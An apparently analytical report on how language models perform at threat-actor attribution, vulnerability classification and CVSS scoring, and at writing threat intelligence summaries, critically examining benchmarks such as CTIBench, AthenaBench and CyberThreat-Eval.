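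Groups also share tools. One practitioner described a company that developed malware for about ten Chinese groups, so an analyst could be sure that an attack came from China without knowing which group was behind it. A second practitioner had seen signs of one threat actor breaking into another's servers and attacking from there. Some attackers avoid custom malware and use programs already on the victim's computers, which leaves analysts less to compare with earlier cases.

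Attackers can plant clues too. A comment in Russian in a program may come from a Russian programmer, or from someone who wants analysts to think it did. Imitating a group's whole way of working used to take considerable expertise, but AI may be making it easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to behave like five well-known groups on simulated networks. In the ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used were ones ATT&CK lists for the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that AI fundamentally undermines attribution based on techniques.

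The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Many groups use the same common techniques, so a set of actions that matches one group's profile may also match several others. The researchers measured overlap with ATT&CK's profiles but did not test whether the imitation would fool an analyst. An agent that copies a group's techniques still lacks the group's servers, private malware and history. The result is more worrying when a language model works from a public description of techniques, because it may have little else to go on.

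### AthenaBench's attribution test

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how well models attribute attacks. The researchers hid the group's name in 50 public reports and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 each named the right group in 52% of cases. Including "plausible" answers, which name a related group, raised GPT-4's score to 86% and Llama 3's to 80%.

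AthenaBench is a larger successor from the same research group. It has six tasks:

| Task | Cases | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence | 3,000 | 92.0% |
| Predict a vulnerability's severity | 2,000 | 85.4% |
| Match an attack scenario to an ATT&CK technique | 500 | 76.0% |
| Match a vulnerability to its CWE category | 2,000 | 71.6% |
| Name the threat actor | 100 | 39.0% |
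| Choose defences against an attack | 500 | 32.6% (F1) |

For the attribution task, Alam and colleagues collected public reports on real attacks from vendors and security blogs. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of facts and replaced the attacking group's name with "they". The researchers told it to omit any sentence that named another group, but to keep facts such as techniques, targets, motives, dates and the attackers' origin. Human reviewers then looked for remaining giveaways, such as "the Russian GRU hacking group", which would reveal APT28.

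Each model reads the list and has to name one threat actor. GPT-5 did best, with 39% correct. GPT-4o scored 35%, and GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 31%. The seven open models ranged from 15% to 26%. These scores are far better than random guessing among dozens of known groups, but even GPT-5 was wrong in most cases.

With only 100 cases, the scores are imprecise. The standard error of GPT-5's score is

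√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so GPT-5's accuracy on a large number of similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 49%. The test can't establish that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o. Even if GPT-5 solved every case that GPT-4o did and four more, two equally good models would differ in such a one-sided way one time in eight. GPT-5's lead over the weakest open model, at 15%, is much too large to be luck.

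Alam and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of reasoning from limited evidence. This is plausible, but they report no scores for human experts on the same 100 summaries. If experts working only from these summaries would also get about 40%, the summaries contain too little evidence for a better model to score much higher.

### Inference or lookup?

When GPT-5 could search the web, its attribution score rose from 39% to 63%. The confidence interval for the higher score is about 53% to 72%, so the improvement is real. However, a model with a search engine can get a case right either by finding out which groups have used similar tools and attacked similar targets before, then weighing the evidence, or simply by finding the report the question came from and copying the name.

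Alam and colleagues say that they paraphrased their sources to make direct retrieval less likely. But their published example, where the correct answer is APT41, includes the names of three malware families (VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS) and the exact addresses of several web pages the attackers used. Paraphrasing doesn't hide such rare names, so anyone who searches for one online will probably find the original report or another that names APT41.

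In one example from a different AthenaBench task, GPT-5 used web search to find the source of a question. It had to choose a defence against an attacker who had plugged a remote-control device into a computer. Alam and colleagues had generated the scenario from an entry in ATT&CK and taken the correct answer from the same catalogue. GPT-5 chose the wrong defence without web search, but with it chose the right one and cited ATT&CK's page on that technique. For attribution, the researchers report only totals, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 additional correct answers GPT-5 found in the same way.

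The 39% without web search may also include some answers recalled from training data. If that data linked DUSTTRAP to APT41, a model can name the group without analyzing how the attackers behaved.

Lookup is still part of an analyst's job. Eleven of the practitioners Saha and colleagues interviewed search public databases for the malware and other files they find. A model saves them time if it can find within a minute that one group used a certain malware family in three earlier attacks. But on the day of a new attack, nobody has published a report that names the culprit. After looking up who has used the tools before, an analyst must infer whether the same group is using them now.

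A better test would let the model search only pages published before the attack, which would give it the sources an analyst would have had but not the answer. Hiding the malware names would also prevent copying, but it would make the task harder than real attribution, because analysts usually have those names. Other developers face the same problem. *AURA* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents for attribution, acknowledges that the agents' web searches might reach data from the test set.

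Models that look up an attribution can also repeat its mistakes. These tests treat the names vendors published as the correct answers, but vendors are sometimes wrong. If a false clue misled the vendor, a model that rejects the clue gets no marks, while repeating the vendor's error earns full marks.

### Newer models on the same tests

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran both attribution tests on newer models, without web search. The table adds their results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the earlier ones.

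| Model | CTIBench, right group | CTIBench, right or related group | AthenaBench, right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |

Newer models do much better on CTIBench than GPT-4 did in 2024, but progress on AthenaBench is less clear. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below the older GPT-5 there, although the difference is well within the margin of error, and Sonnet 4.6 still got more than half of the cases wrong. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

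Surprisingly, the same model can score 74% on one attribution test and 33% on the other. Berriche and colleagues emphasise the different scoring rules, such as CTIBench's credit for naming a related group. In one case, Llama 3.3 answered Transparent Tribe when the correct answer was SideCopy. That answer counts under CTIBench's rule but is wrong under the stricter one.

But their own results suggest that most of the gap comes from the cases themselves rather than the scoring. When they graded both tests by the same rule, GPT-5.4 still scored 40 points lower on AthenaBench than on CTIBench (30% versus 70%), as did Sonnet 4.6 (42% versus 82%).

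The most likely reason models score higher on CTIBench than on AthenaBench is that they have memorized its reports. These were all public by mid-2024, so newer models may well have been trained on them. CTIBench's questions also seem to keep much of the original wording, with a placeholder for the name, so a model that has memorized the report only has to fill in the blank. AthenaBench's paraphrased lists make recall harder. Its groups may also be more obscure or more alike, and the published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. Either way, the AthenaBench score is probably the better guide to how a model would do on an unfamiliar attack.

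The two tests also rank the models differently. Across ten models, Berriche and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of only 0.24, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. How a test is run also affects scores, at least for weaker models. Llama 3.3 scored 26% on AthenaBench in the original study, 0% when Berriche and colleagues re-ran the test as released, and 18% after they standardised the settings. A difference of a few points on either test is therefore a poor reason for a security team to choose one model over another.

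Small specialised models can look far better than general ones on their developers' own tests. *CyLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified the threat actor in 40% of cases, while a specialised model with about a billion parameters did so in 80%. Some of this difference may come from the answer key. In one example, which involved Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the expected threat actor was Mirai. OpenAI's o1 answered "outside attacker", which the paper treats as a failure. But Mirai is a network of hijacked devices (a botnet), not a person or group. If the model knew only which flaw the attackers had used, "outside attacker" was the more careful answer, since many people could exploit Log4Shell.

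### When the right answer is no name

Analysts often decline to attribute an attack. CISA, for example, named nobody in its account of the GeoServer break-in, but a model that did the same in AthenaBench would get no credit. The prompt requires the model to end its answer with a threat actor's name and nothing else, and doesn't mention that it can say the evidence is insufficient. The answer therefore takes the same form whether the model's confidence is high or low.

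All 100 cases in AthenaBench also involve groups that already have a name. Real analysts sometimes encounter a new group, or activity they can't yet connect to anyone. AthenaBench can't show whether a model would recognise such a case or pick the most similar group it knows. CTIBench has the same gap, since the answer for each of its 50 reports is a known group.

A test could fix this by including attacks by new groups and penalising wrong names. Suppose a right name earns one point, a wrong name loses one and declining to answer scores zero. GPT-5's 39 right and 61 wrong answers would total −22. A more cautious model that named a group in only 30 of the 100 cases and got 25 right would score +20, although it named fewer groups correctly. The cautious model is better for an analyst who has to defend the attribution in public.

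Partial answers also deserve credit. The practitioner who described the shared Chinese malware could identify the country but not the group, and knowing the country can be enough to decide what to protect first. AURA is designed to name both a group and a possible country, which is closer to how analysts report what they know.

### Candidates or a verdict?

The best case for using models in attribution is that they can suggest groups for an analyst to investigate. Nine of the practitioners Saha and colleagues interviewed said that keeping up with threat actors was largely manual and took a lot of reading. A model can search far more reports than a person can, including those that use a different name for the same group.

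A wrong suggestion does little harm if the analyst checks it, and it can be useful if it names a related group. Related groups may share tools or targets, so a report on one can help the analyst decide what to look for next. On CTIBench, GPT-4 scored 52% when only the right group counted and 86% when related groups also counted, which suggests that models are considerably better at getting close to the right group than at naming it. The 86% comes from well-known public cases, though, and would probably be lower for new attacks.

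The most useful measure for this purpose would be how often the right group appears in a list of, say, five candidates. CTIBench and AthenaBench don't provide it because they score a single answer. AURA comes closer by also counting a case as solved when the right group is among the top two candidates.

Letting a model decide on one name is much harder to justify. Without web search, the highest AthenaBench score here is Sonnet 4.6's 47%. GPT-5 scored 63% with web search, but that may depend on finding reports that wouldn't exist for a new attack. The model normally lacks the private records that human analysts rely on, and attackers can plant false clues in the evidence it does have. Mezzi and colleagues, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found models' attributions inconsistent and overconfident, so a model's stated confidence may not help. If an analyst publishes the wrong name, other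 reports may repeat it, and a model that later searches the web could find several sources that seem to agree.

Human analysts make mistakes too, and without their scores on the same cases, nobody can say that a model is worse at naming a group from a short summary. But a human team can explain which evidence it relied on, ask other organisations for more and withhold judgement if the answer is still unclear. A model with the right tools could do some of this, but having it name one group from one summary doesn't test those abilities.

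An analyst who wants a model to suggest who carried out an attack should ask for several candidates, including "unknown group", with the evidence for and against each and the date and source of every claim. The analyst can then check whether the sources are independent or all rely on the same vendor's report. The evidence against each candidate is especially important because people who have just read a plausible name tend to notice whatever fits it.

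## How well do models classify, score and summarize vulnerabilities?

Organisations constantly have to decide which software flaws to fix first, though they can often manage without knowing who attacked them. Language models can help by naming the kind of mistake behind each new vulnerability, scoring its severity and summarising it for the people who install the patches. GPT-5's severity ratings on AthenaBench are off by more than one point on average on a ten-point scale, so its score of 85.4% is less impressive than it sounds.

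### Why defenders want help

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that in the middle of the year FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, expected only about 66,000 CVEs for 2026.

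Some of these entries may not be vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel's developers published the third-highest number of CVEs in 2025, and they assign them on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug" (Jericho, 2026, *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*).

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 495 can include CVEs from earlier years, so the share of newly published CVEs that attackers exploited may be smaller. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones, equal to about 1.8% of that year's CVEs, but attackers had exploited only 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of the year.

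The count also varies by source. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and attacked in the first eight months of 2026. On any of these counts, a defender who knew which flaws attackers would choose could leave nearly all the others for later. Nobody knows this in advance, so many teams start with the severity score in the public record.

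### What the National Vulnerability Database still adds

That record has become less complete. Analysts at NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to aim to study every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which NIST calls enrichment. They enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020 and the backlog kept growing. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every CVE.

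NIST now gives priority to enriching three groups of CVEs: flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*). NIST still publishes the other CVEs but marks them "lowest priority" and has not scheduled them for enrichment. It also moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment for a particular CVE.

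NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided one. That organisation is often the company that made the software, so defenders lose an independent second opinion. A model could score each CVE within seconds, and its score could serve as that second opinion if it is accurate enough.

### Naming the weakness

Alam and colleagues built AthenaBench's CWE task from 2,000 vulnerability descriptions that the NVD published between January and July 2025. GPT-5 chose the same category as the NVD in 71.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 71.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.2% and the smallest Llama in 42.8%. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the top three are effectively tied.

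This tie is surprising because GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 24 points at matching attack scenarios to ATT&CK techniques. When models of such different ability tie, the remaining errors probably come more from the descriptions and the answer key than from the models.

In one example from Dixit and colleagues' own test of a smaller model, a CVE describes a flaw in an NVIDIA driver that could give an attacker "unauthorized access to files". The model answered CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), but the NVD's label is CWE-125 (reading beyond the end of a memory buffer). Nobody could infer that label from the description. NIST's analysts can look up the manufacturer's original advisory, but the model had only the description.

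The older CTIBench has similar cases. One describes a SonicWall product that a remote user could access with an existing SSH key, a digital login credential. Alam and colleagues' answer key classifies this flaw as CWE-1188, an insecure default setting. All five models got it wrong, and two chose CWE-798, a credential built into the product, which is a sensible reading of the text.

CWE also nests specific categories inside general ones, and an exact-match test counts a closely related category as wrong. Dixit and colleagues' model labelled one memory error CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) where the NVD had CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow), though a developer would look for much the same bug in either case.

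Other features of AthenaBench make the task easier than real work. Alam and colleagues kept only CVEs with exactly one CWE label, which would exclude the GeoServer flaw. They also dropped CVEs with descriptions shorter than 25 words. Rare weaknesses are also hard to classify. Dixit and colleagues' model was almost perfect on common weaknesses such as cross-site scripting, but it correctly classified only 7% of the 3,023 test CVEs whose weaknesses fell outside the 100 most common in its training data.

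### How eight judgements become one score

A CVSS score comes from eight questions, called metrics, about what an attacker needs and what damage the attack does. The list of answers is called a vector. Each answer has a fixed numerical weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

CVE-2024-0003, one of Dixit and colleagues' examples, shows how much can depend on one metric. The flaw is in Purity, the software on a company's data storage devices. According to the description, a "malicious user" could use a "remote administrative service" to create an account with privileged access. NIST's score corresponds to these answers:

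| Metric | What it asks | NIST's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | Does success depend on conditions that the attacker can't control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | High | 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Does another person have to do something? | None | 0.85 |
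| Scope | Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary? | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much data can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | High | 0.56 |

When Scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

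Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 1.23

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

The total is 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2, a High score. The model's answers matched NIST's on seven metrics, but it answered that the attacker needed no privileges. This changes the weight for privileges from 0.27 to 0.85, which raises exploitability to 3.89 and the score to 9.8, a Critical score.

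NIST's analysts seem to have inferred from the word "administrative" that an attacker must already be an administrator. The model apparently took "malicious user" to mean an outsider. Dixit and colleagues consider both readings defensible because the description is ambiguous. A defender who relied on the model would treat an insider risk as an emergency.

### What a severity score of 85.4% means

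In AthenaBench's severity task, the model reads a description and gives the eight answers, and a program calculates the CVSS score. Alam and colleagues then measure how far this score is from the official one, on average, and convert the distance into a percentage:

Accuracy = 1 − average error ÷ 7.7

GPT-5's accuracy of 85.4% means that its scores were off by about 1.1 points on average. That is 14.6% of the 7.7-point gap between the lowest official score in the test, 2.3, and the highest, 10. If the right score is 8.0, an overestimate of this size would give 9.1 and move the flaw from High to Critical. The 85.4% is not the share of flaws that GPT-5 scored correctly, which the benchmark doesn't report.

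Even a program that answered 7.0 for every vulnerability, without reading anything, would score about 80% on this kind of accuracy, with an average error of about 1.5 points. This estimate uses the severity mix in Dixit and colleagues' collection of CVEs from 2024 (13% Critical, 36% High, 49% Medium and 2% Low) and assumes that the typical score in each band is near its middle. It is rough because the mix in AthenaBench may differ somewhat.

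| Model | AthenaBench accuracy | Average error in CVSS points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 1.3 |
| Always answering 7.0 (estimate) | 80% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.8% | 2.8 |

GPT-5 beats the program that reads nothing by only about 0.4 points, and both Llama models do worse than that program. These results don't support the conclusion Alam and colleagues draw from the high percentages, that models can score severity reliably because CVSS is so structured.

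### Which metrics models get wrong

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 31,000 CVEs and compared their accuracy on each metric with that of always giving the most common answer. GPT-5 was the best model overall. It got User Interaction right 89% of the time, compared with 63% for the most common answer, and Attack Vector 88% of the time, compared with 73%. On Attack Complexity it scored 84.7%, barely better than the 83.9% from always answering "Low". Its weakest metrics were Availability, at 68%, and Privileges Required, at 72%.

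The six models made many of the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained another program to combine all six models' answers, its average accuracy was only 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. The exact overlap in errors is uncertain because the researchers report that all six models were wrong about Attack Complexity for 17.9% of CVEs, which can't be right if GPT-5 was wrong for only 15.3%.

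Dixit and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. With only a prompt, it labelled 62% of flaws Critical, compared with NIST's 13%, and chose the right severity band for 21%. The model also answered the eight questions that determine a CVSS score, but the score it gave matched the one calculated from those answers in only 3.4% of cases. When a calculator worked out the score and band from the answers, the band was right 43.5% of the time. It is therefore better to ask a model only for the eight answers and have ordinary software do the arithmetic.

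The researchers then trained the model for two and a half hours on about 40,000 CVEs from 2022 and 2023, and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It chose the right severity band for 69.9% of them, and its average error was 0.85 points, which would score 89% under AthenaBench's formula. The two tests use different CVEs, so this doesn't prove that a small trained model beats GPT-5. But a traditional program that only counts words and phrases had an average error of 0.94 points, so a low average error requires little understanding of the flaw.

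After training on NIST's labels, the model also rated too many flaws Critical. It gave 7,568 flaws that rating, compared with NIST's 4,800, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings matched NIST's. The model got all eight answers right for 48.8% of the flaws and exactly one wrong for another 25.5%. In 38% of the cases with one wrong answer, the error was in Privileges Required, as it was for CVE-2024-0003.

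### How far human scorers disagree

These scores measure how closely models match the official vector, but experts often disagree about what that vector should be. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common kinds of vulnerability. They scored Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope inconsistently, even for widespread flaws such as cross-site scripting. Problems with the metrics explained more of the disagreement than the participants' experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents did.

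People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity rating. The share of ratings that changed may be lower. The study's design gave each person four vulnerabilities, so if the 68% counts everyone who changed at least one rating, a change in about a quarter of the ratings would be enough to produce it.

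In an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, described by Wunder and colleagues, 38% of people's ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. Dixit and colleagues' trained model differed from the NVD in 30% of cases. The comparison favors the model, because it had learned from NIST's own labels, whereas the people had no such training and used an older version of CVSS with different bands. Still, the people's disagreement with the NVD shows that the model's 30% disagreement is not strictly a 30% error rate.

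A fairer test would have several experts score each flaw independently and check whether the model's score falls within their range. It would also separate mistakes from disagreements between experts. Dixit and colleagues' model made a clear mistake on a bug in the robotics program RoboDK. According to its description, the bug could cause a crash, and NIST scored it 3.3. The model scored it 7.8, probably because memory errors of this type are usually serious.

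### Conditions that summaries leave out

A useful summary of a vulnerability gives its CVE number, the affected versions and the conditions an attacker needs to exploit it. Ordinary software can copy the number from the official record and check that a model hasn't changed it. It can do the same for the versions if someone has listed them in a standard form, although NIST no longer does this for most low-priority CVEs. The conditions are harder to check because the record often omits them.

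Jafarikhah and colleagues showed GPT-4o a small sample of its own wrong answers and asked what information would have helped. It listed missing details such as required privileges, user interaction and configuration. A model's explanation of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but results from Dixit and colleagues support this one. Their trained model chose the right severity band for 62% of the CVEs with the shortest descriptions and about 74% of those with longer ones. Some descriptions have very little detail. One Microsoft entry, for example, contains only the names of three products and the phrase "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". Jafarikhah and colleagues, however, found no strong correlation between description length and accuracy, perhaps because extra length stops helping once a description has the basic facts.

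CVSS has no option for "not stated", so a scorer with an incomplete description has to guess, and an analyst given only a score of 9.8 can't see the guess. In a written summary, a model can instead report that the description omits whether an attacker needs an account, so the analyst knows what to look up.

Giving the model more of the official record has little practical benefit. On 1,000 CVEs from 2024, Jafarikhah and colleagues added the list of affected products and the CWE label to the description, and accuracy barely changed. Adding the CVE number raised accuracy a lot, but only because the models could recall the known score for that number. This doesn't help with a new CVE that has no score, and for an old one, a defender can look up the score in the database without the risk that the model gets it wrong. The manufacturer's advisory is a more promising addition, since it may contain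 the missing conditions.

Searching the web for more details about a vulnerability can mislead a model. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes fake AI-generated exploits as common for high-profile flaws, but the researchers' most common reason for rejecting a code repository is that it contains no exploit, only a write-up or a placeholder. A model that mistakes such a repository for an exploit could tell an analyst that attackers have a working one when none exists.

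### Severity and urgency

Even with a perfect severity score, a defender would still need other information to decide what to patch first. Wunder and colleagues note FIRST's warning that CVSS measures severity, not risk. The base score describes only the flaw and is the same for everyone, while the urgency of a patch depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and on the defender's own systems. Whether the right score for CVE-2024-0003 is 7.2 or 9.8, a company can ignore it if it doesn't own the affected storage devices, but not if it keeps all its backups on them, especially if the administrative service is open to the internet.

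Severity is a poor filter even for the average defender. If 13% of this year's 100,000 CVEs are Critical, as in 2024, and 1.4% are exploited, there would be about 13,000 Critical flaws and 1,400 exploited ones. Even if every exploited flaw were Critical, attackers would be using only about one in nine Critical flaws. Dixit and colleagues' model labels too many flaws Critical, which makes the list of Critical flaws even longer.

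*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritising vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the organisation's own systems and the effect on its business. A model that reads only a CVE description has none of this information. Asking it to predict exploitation instead is not a good substitute. Dixit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Roytman in which the best language models predicted exploitation worse than existing statistical models and cost orders of magnitude more to run.

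A public exploit doesn't prove that an attack has happened either. VulnCheck tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of the 2025 CVEs, roughly a fifth, but attackers had used only 1% of all 2025 CVEs by the end of the year. Much of the AI-generated exploit code was fake or didn't work.

Lists of exploited flaws are better evidence, but they can be late or incomplete. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 had been attacked on or before the day they were published. The median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

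On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of CVEs in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records. Baines reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) that attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours. VulnCheck detected the attacks using decoy copies of the software, and by 4 December it had recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. A clinic would not have learned of these attacks from a model that relied on that catalogue.

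## How often do model-written intelligence reports contain invented or missing facts?

Language models can add mistakes of their own when they write threat intelligence reports, and published error rates vary widely. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), security analysts at Google compared summaries of real incidents and noted factual errors in the model's version 42% of the time. In CyberThreat-Eval, the Microsoft benchmark by Chen and colleagues, 12% to 31% of the indicators of compromise (IoCs) that models listed were wrong. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, about 5% of the footnotes in one report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong.

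Averaging these numbers would not produce a general hallucination rate, because each is a share of something different. Suppose every statement a model writes has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a report with 20 statements contains at least one error is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or 46%. For a report with five statements it is 14%. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of 3% for a model that gets something wrong in nearly half of its longer reports.

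To calculate the share of facts a model left out, experts first have to list every fact the report should contain. This takes time, so many results cover only what the model wrote. Chen and colleagues' main results, for example, give precision for IoCs but not recall.

| Source | What the percentages are shares of | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 211 comparisons of two summaries | 42% | 35% |
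| Kramer and colleagues | 75 model drafts that analysts edited | 59% | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | IoCs | 12–31% of those listed | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ATT&CK techniques | 65–82% of those listed | 77–86% of those in the answer key |
| heise online | 492 footnotes in one report | 5% | – |

### Summaries of 50 incidents at Google

When Google's security team closes an investigation, an analyst writes a short summary for affected colleagues, auditors and lawyers. Kramer and colleagues took 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023, ten for each of five types of incident, such as phishing and malware. They gave the investigators' notes to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and asked it to write the summary. The notes contained everything the model needed, so it only had to report them faithfully.

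Fifteen analysts then read the notes for a case alongside two unlabelled summaries, one by the model and one written at the time by a colleague. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in the rest. In explaining their choices, they mentioned factual errors in the model's summary 89 times and missing details 73 times. Each of the model's 50 summaries appeared in about four comparisons, so these totals could include the same mistake up to about four times.

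Some of the errors were invented claims. One summary stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which was not in the notes. Another gave the internal codename of an incident as the name of the malware. A third implied that some malware never ran, although its first stage did. A lawyer relying on that summary would have underestimated the damage.

People seem to have left out details about as often as the model did. Analysts praised the model's summary for including relevant details 87 times (41%), often because the human one lacked them. But they found factual errors in the human summaries only 9 times (4%), about a tenth as often as in the model's.

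The prompt probably caused some of the omissions. It called for two or three sentences that avoided technical words, and the analysts complained that technical details were missing. They noted omissions most often for malware, in 26 of 42 comparisons, compared with 11 of 43 for cryptocurrency mining.

In a second experiment, analysts turned 75 of the model's drafts into finished summaries. They reported correcting at least minor factual errors in 44 drafts (59%) and adding details to 54 (72%). Both figures were much higher than in the first experiment, which used the same model and incidents, probably because analysts now had to fix every mistake they saw rather than just choose the better of two texts. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but this difference could be due to chance.

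Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the human summary in 17, and had no preference in 17. This is good evidence that a model and an analyst together can write a summary that other analysts like, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody counted the errors left in the edited drafts. The comparison may also be unfair to the human summaries, because the people who wrote them were in the middle of real investigations and probably had less time. Kramer and colleagues had also collected summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment, which would have been a better baseline.

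### Microsoft's test of the whole workflow

CyberThreat-Eval covers more of an analyst's job, from choosing articles to drafting the report. Chen and colleagues tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI models that Microsoft had fine-tuned on its own security data.

In the triage test, the models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved further work. They found nearly all the useful ones, with recall above 0.9, but their precision was never higher than 0.4. The published recall figures imply that only 99 articles were worth keeping, so an analyst who kept all 488 would have had a precision of 0.2. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o kept 273 articles and missed one of the 99. If the test used all 488 articles, an analyst relying on the model would have had 215 fewer to read and missed one useful article, which many teams would accept. When GPT-4o read the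 full articles, it missed none but kept 326.

The models were worse at deciding what to read first. Their priority scores, on a 1-to-5 scale, matched the experts' in 55% to 60% of cases.

Next, the models searched the web for more information on 55 incidents. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident that added something to the original article, o3-mini found 3.0, and the fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models may search less because they already learned about the incidents in training. A report can't include facts from pages the model never opened unless the model remembers those facts.

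Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the drafts. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had the highest precision for IoCs, at 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary version, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, at 0.69. Errors such as the commit ID that a model labeled as a malware hash lower this precision. The models did much worse on ATT&CK techniques, where none had a precision above 0.35 or a recall above 0.23.

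For 412 articles, the models also wrote a profile of the threat actor and an explanation of how the attack happened, which Chen and colleagues call the root cause. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Text | Criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Accuracy | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Threat actor | Completeness | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Threat actor | Clarity | 2.0 | 4.8 |
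| Root cause | Accuracy | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Root cause | Completeness | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Root cause | Clarity | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Both models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at profiling the group behind it. An article about an attack normally describes the method, while a good profile of the group needs facts from many other sources. o3-mini's profiles were as clear as its explanations but less accurate and less complete, so clear writing isn't a reliable sign that the facts are right.

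GPT-4o assigned these scores, using the source article and criteria that experts had helped to write. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time, after two rounds of adjusting its instructions on about 100 articles. If they measured the agreement on those same articles, it would probably be lower on new ones. The threat-actor scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are also suspicious, because they are within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely, so one set of scores may be a copying error.

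### Correct format, wrong contents

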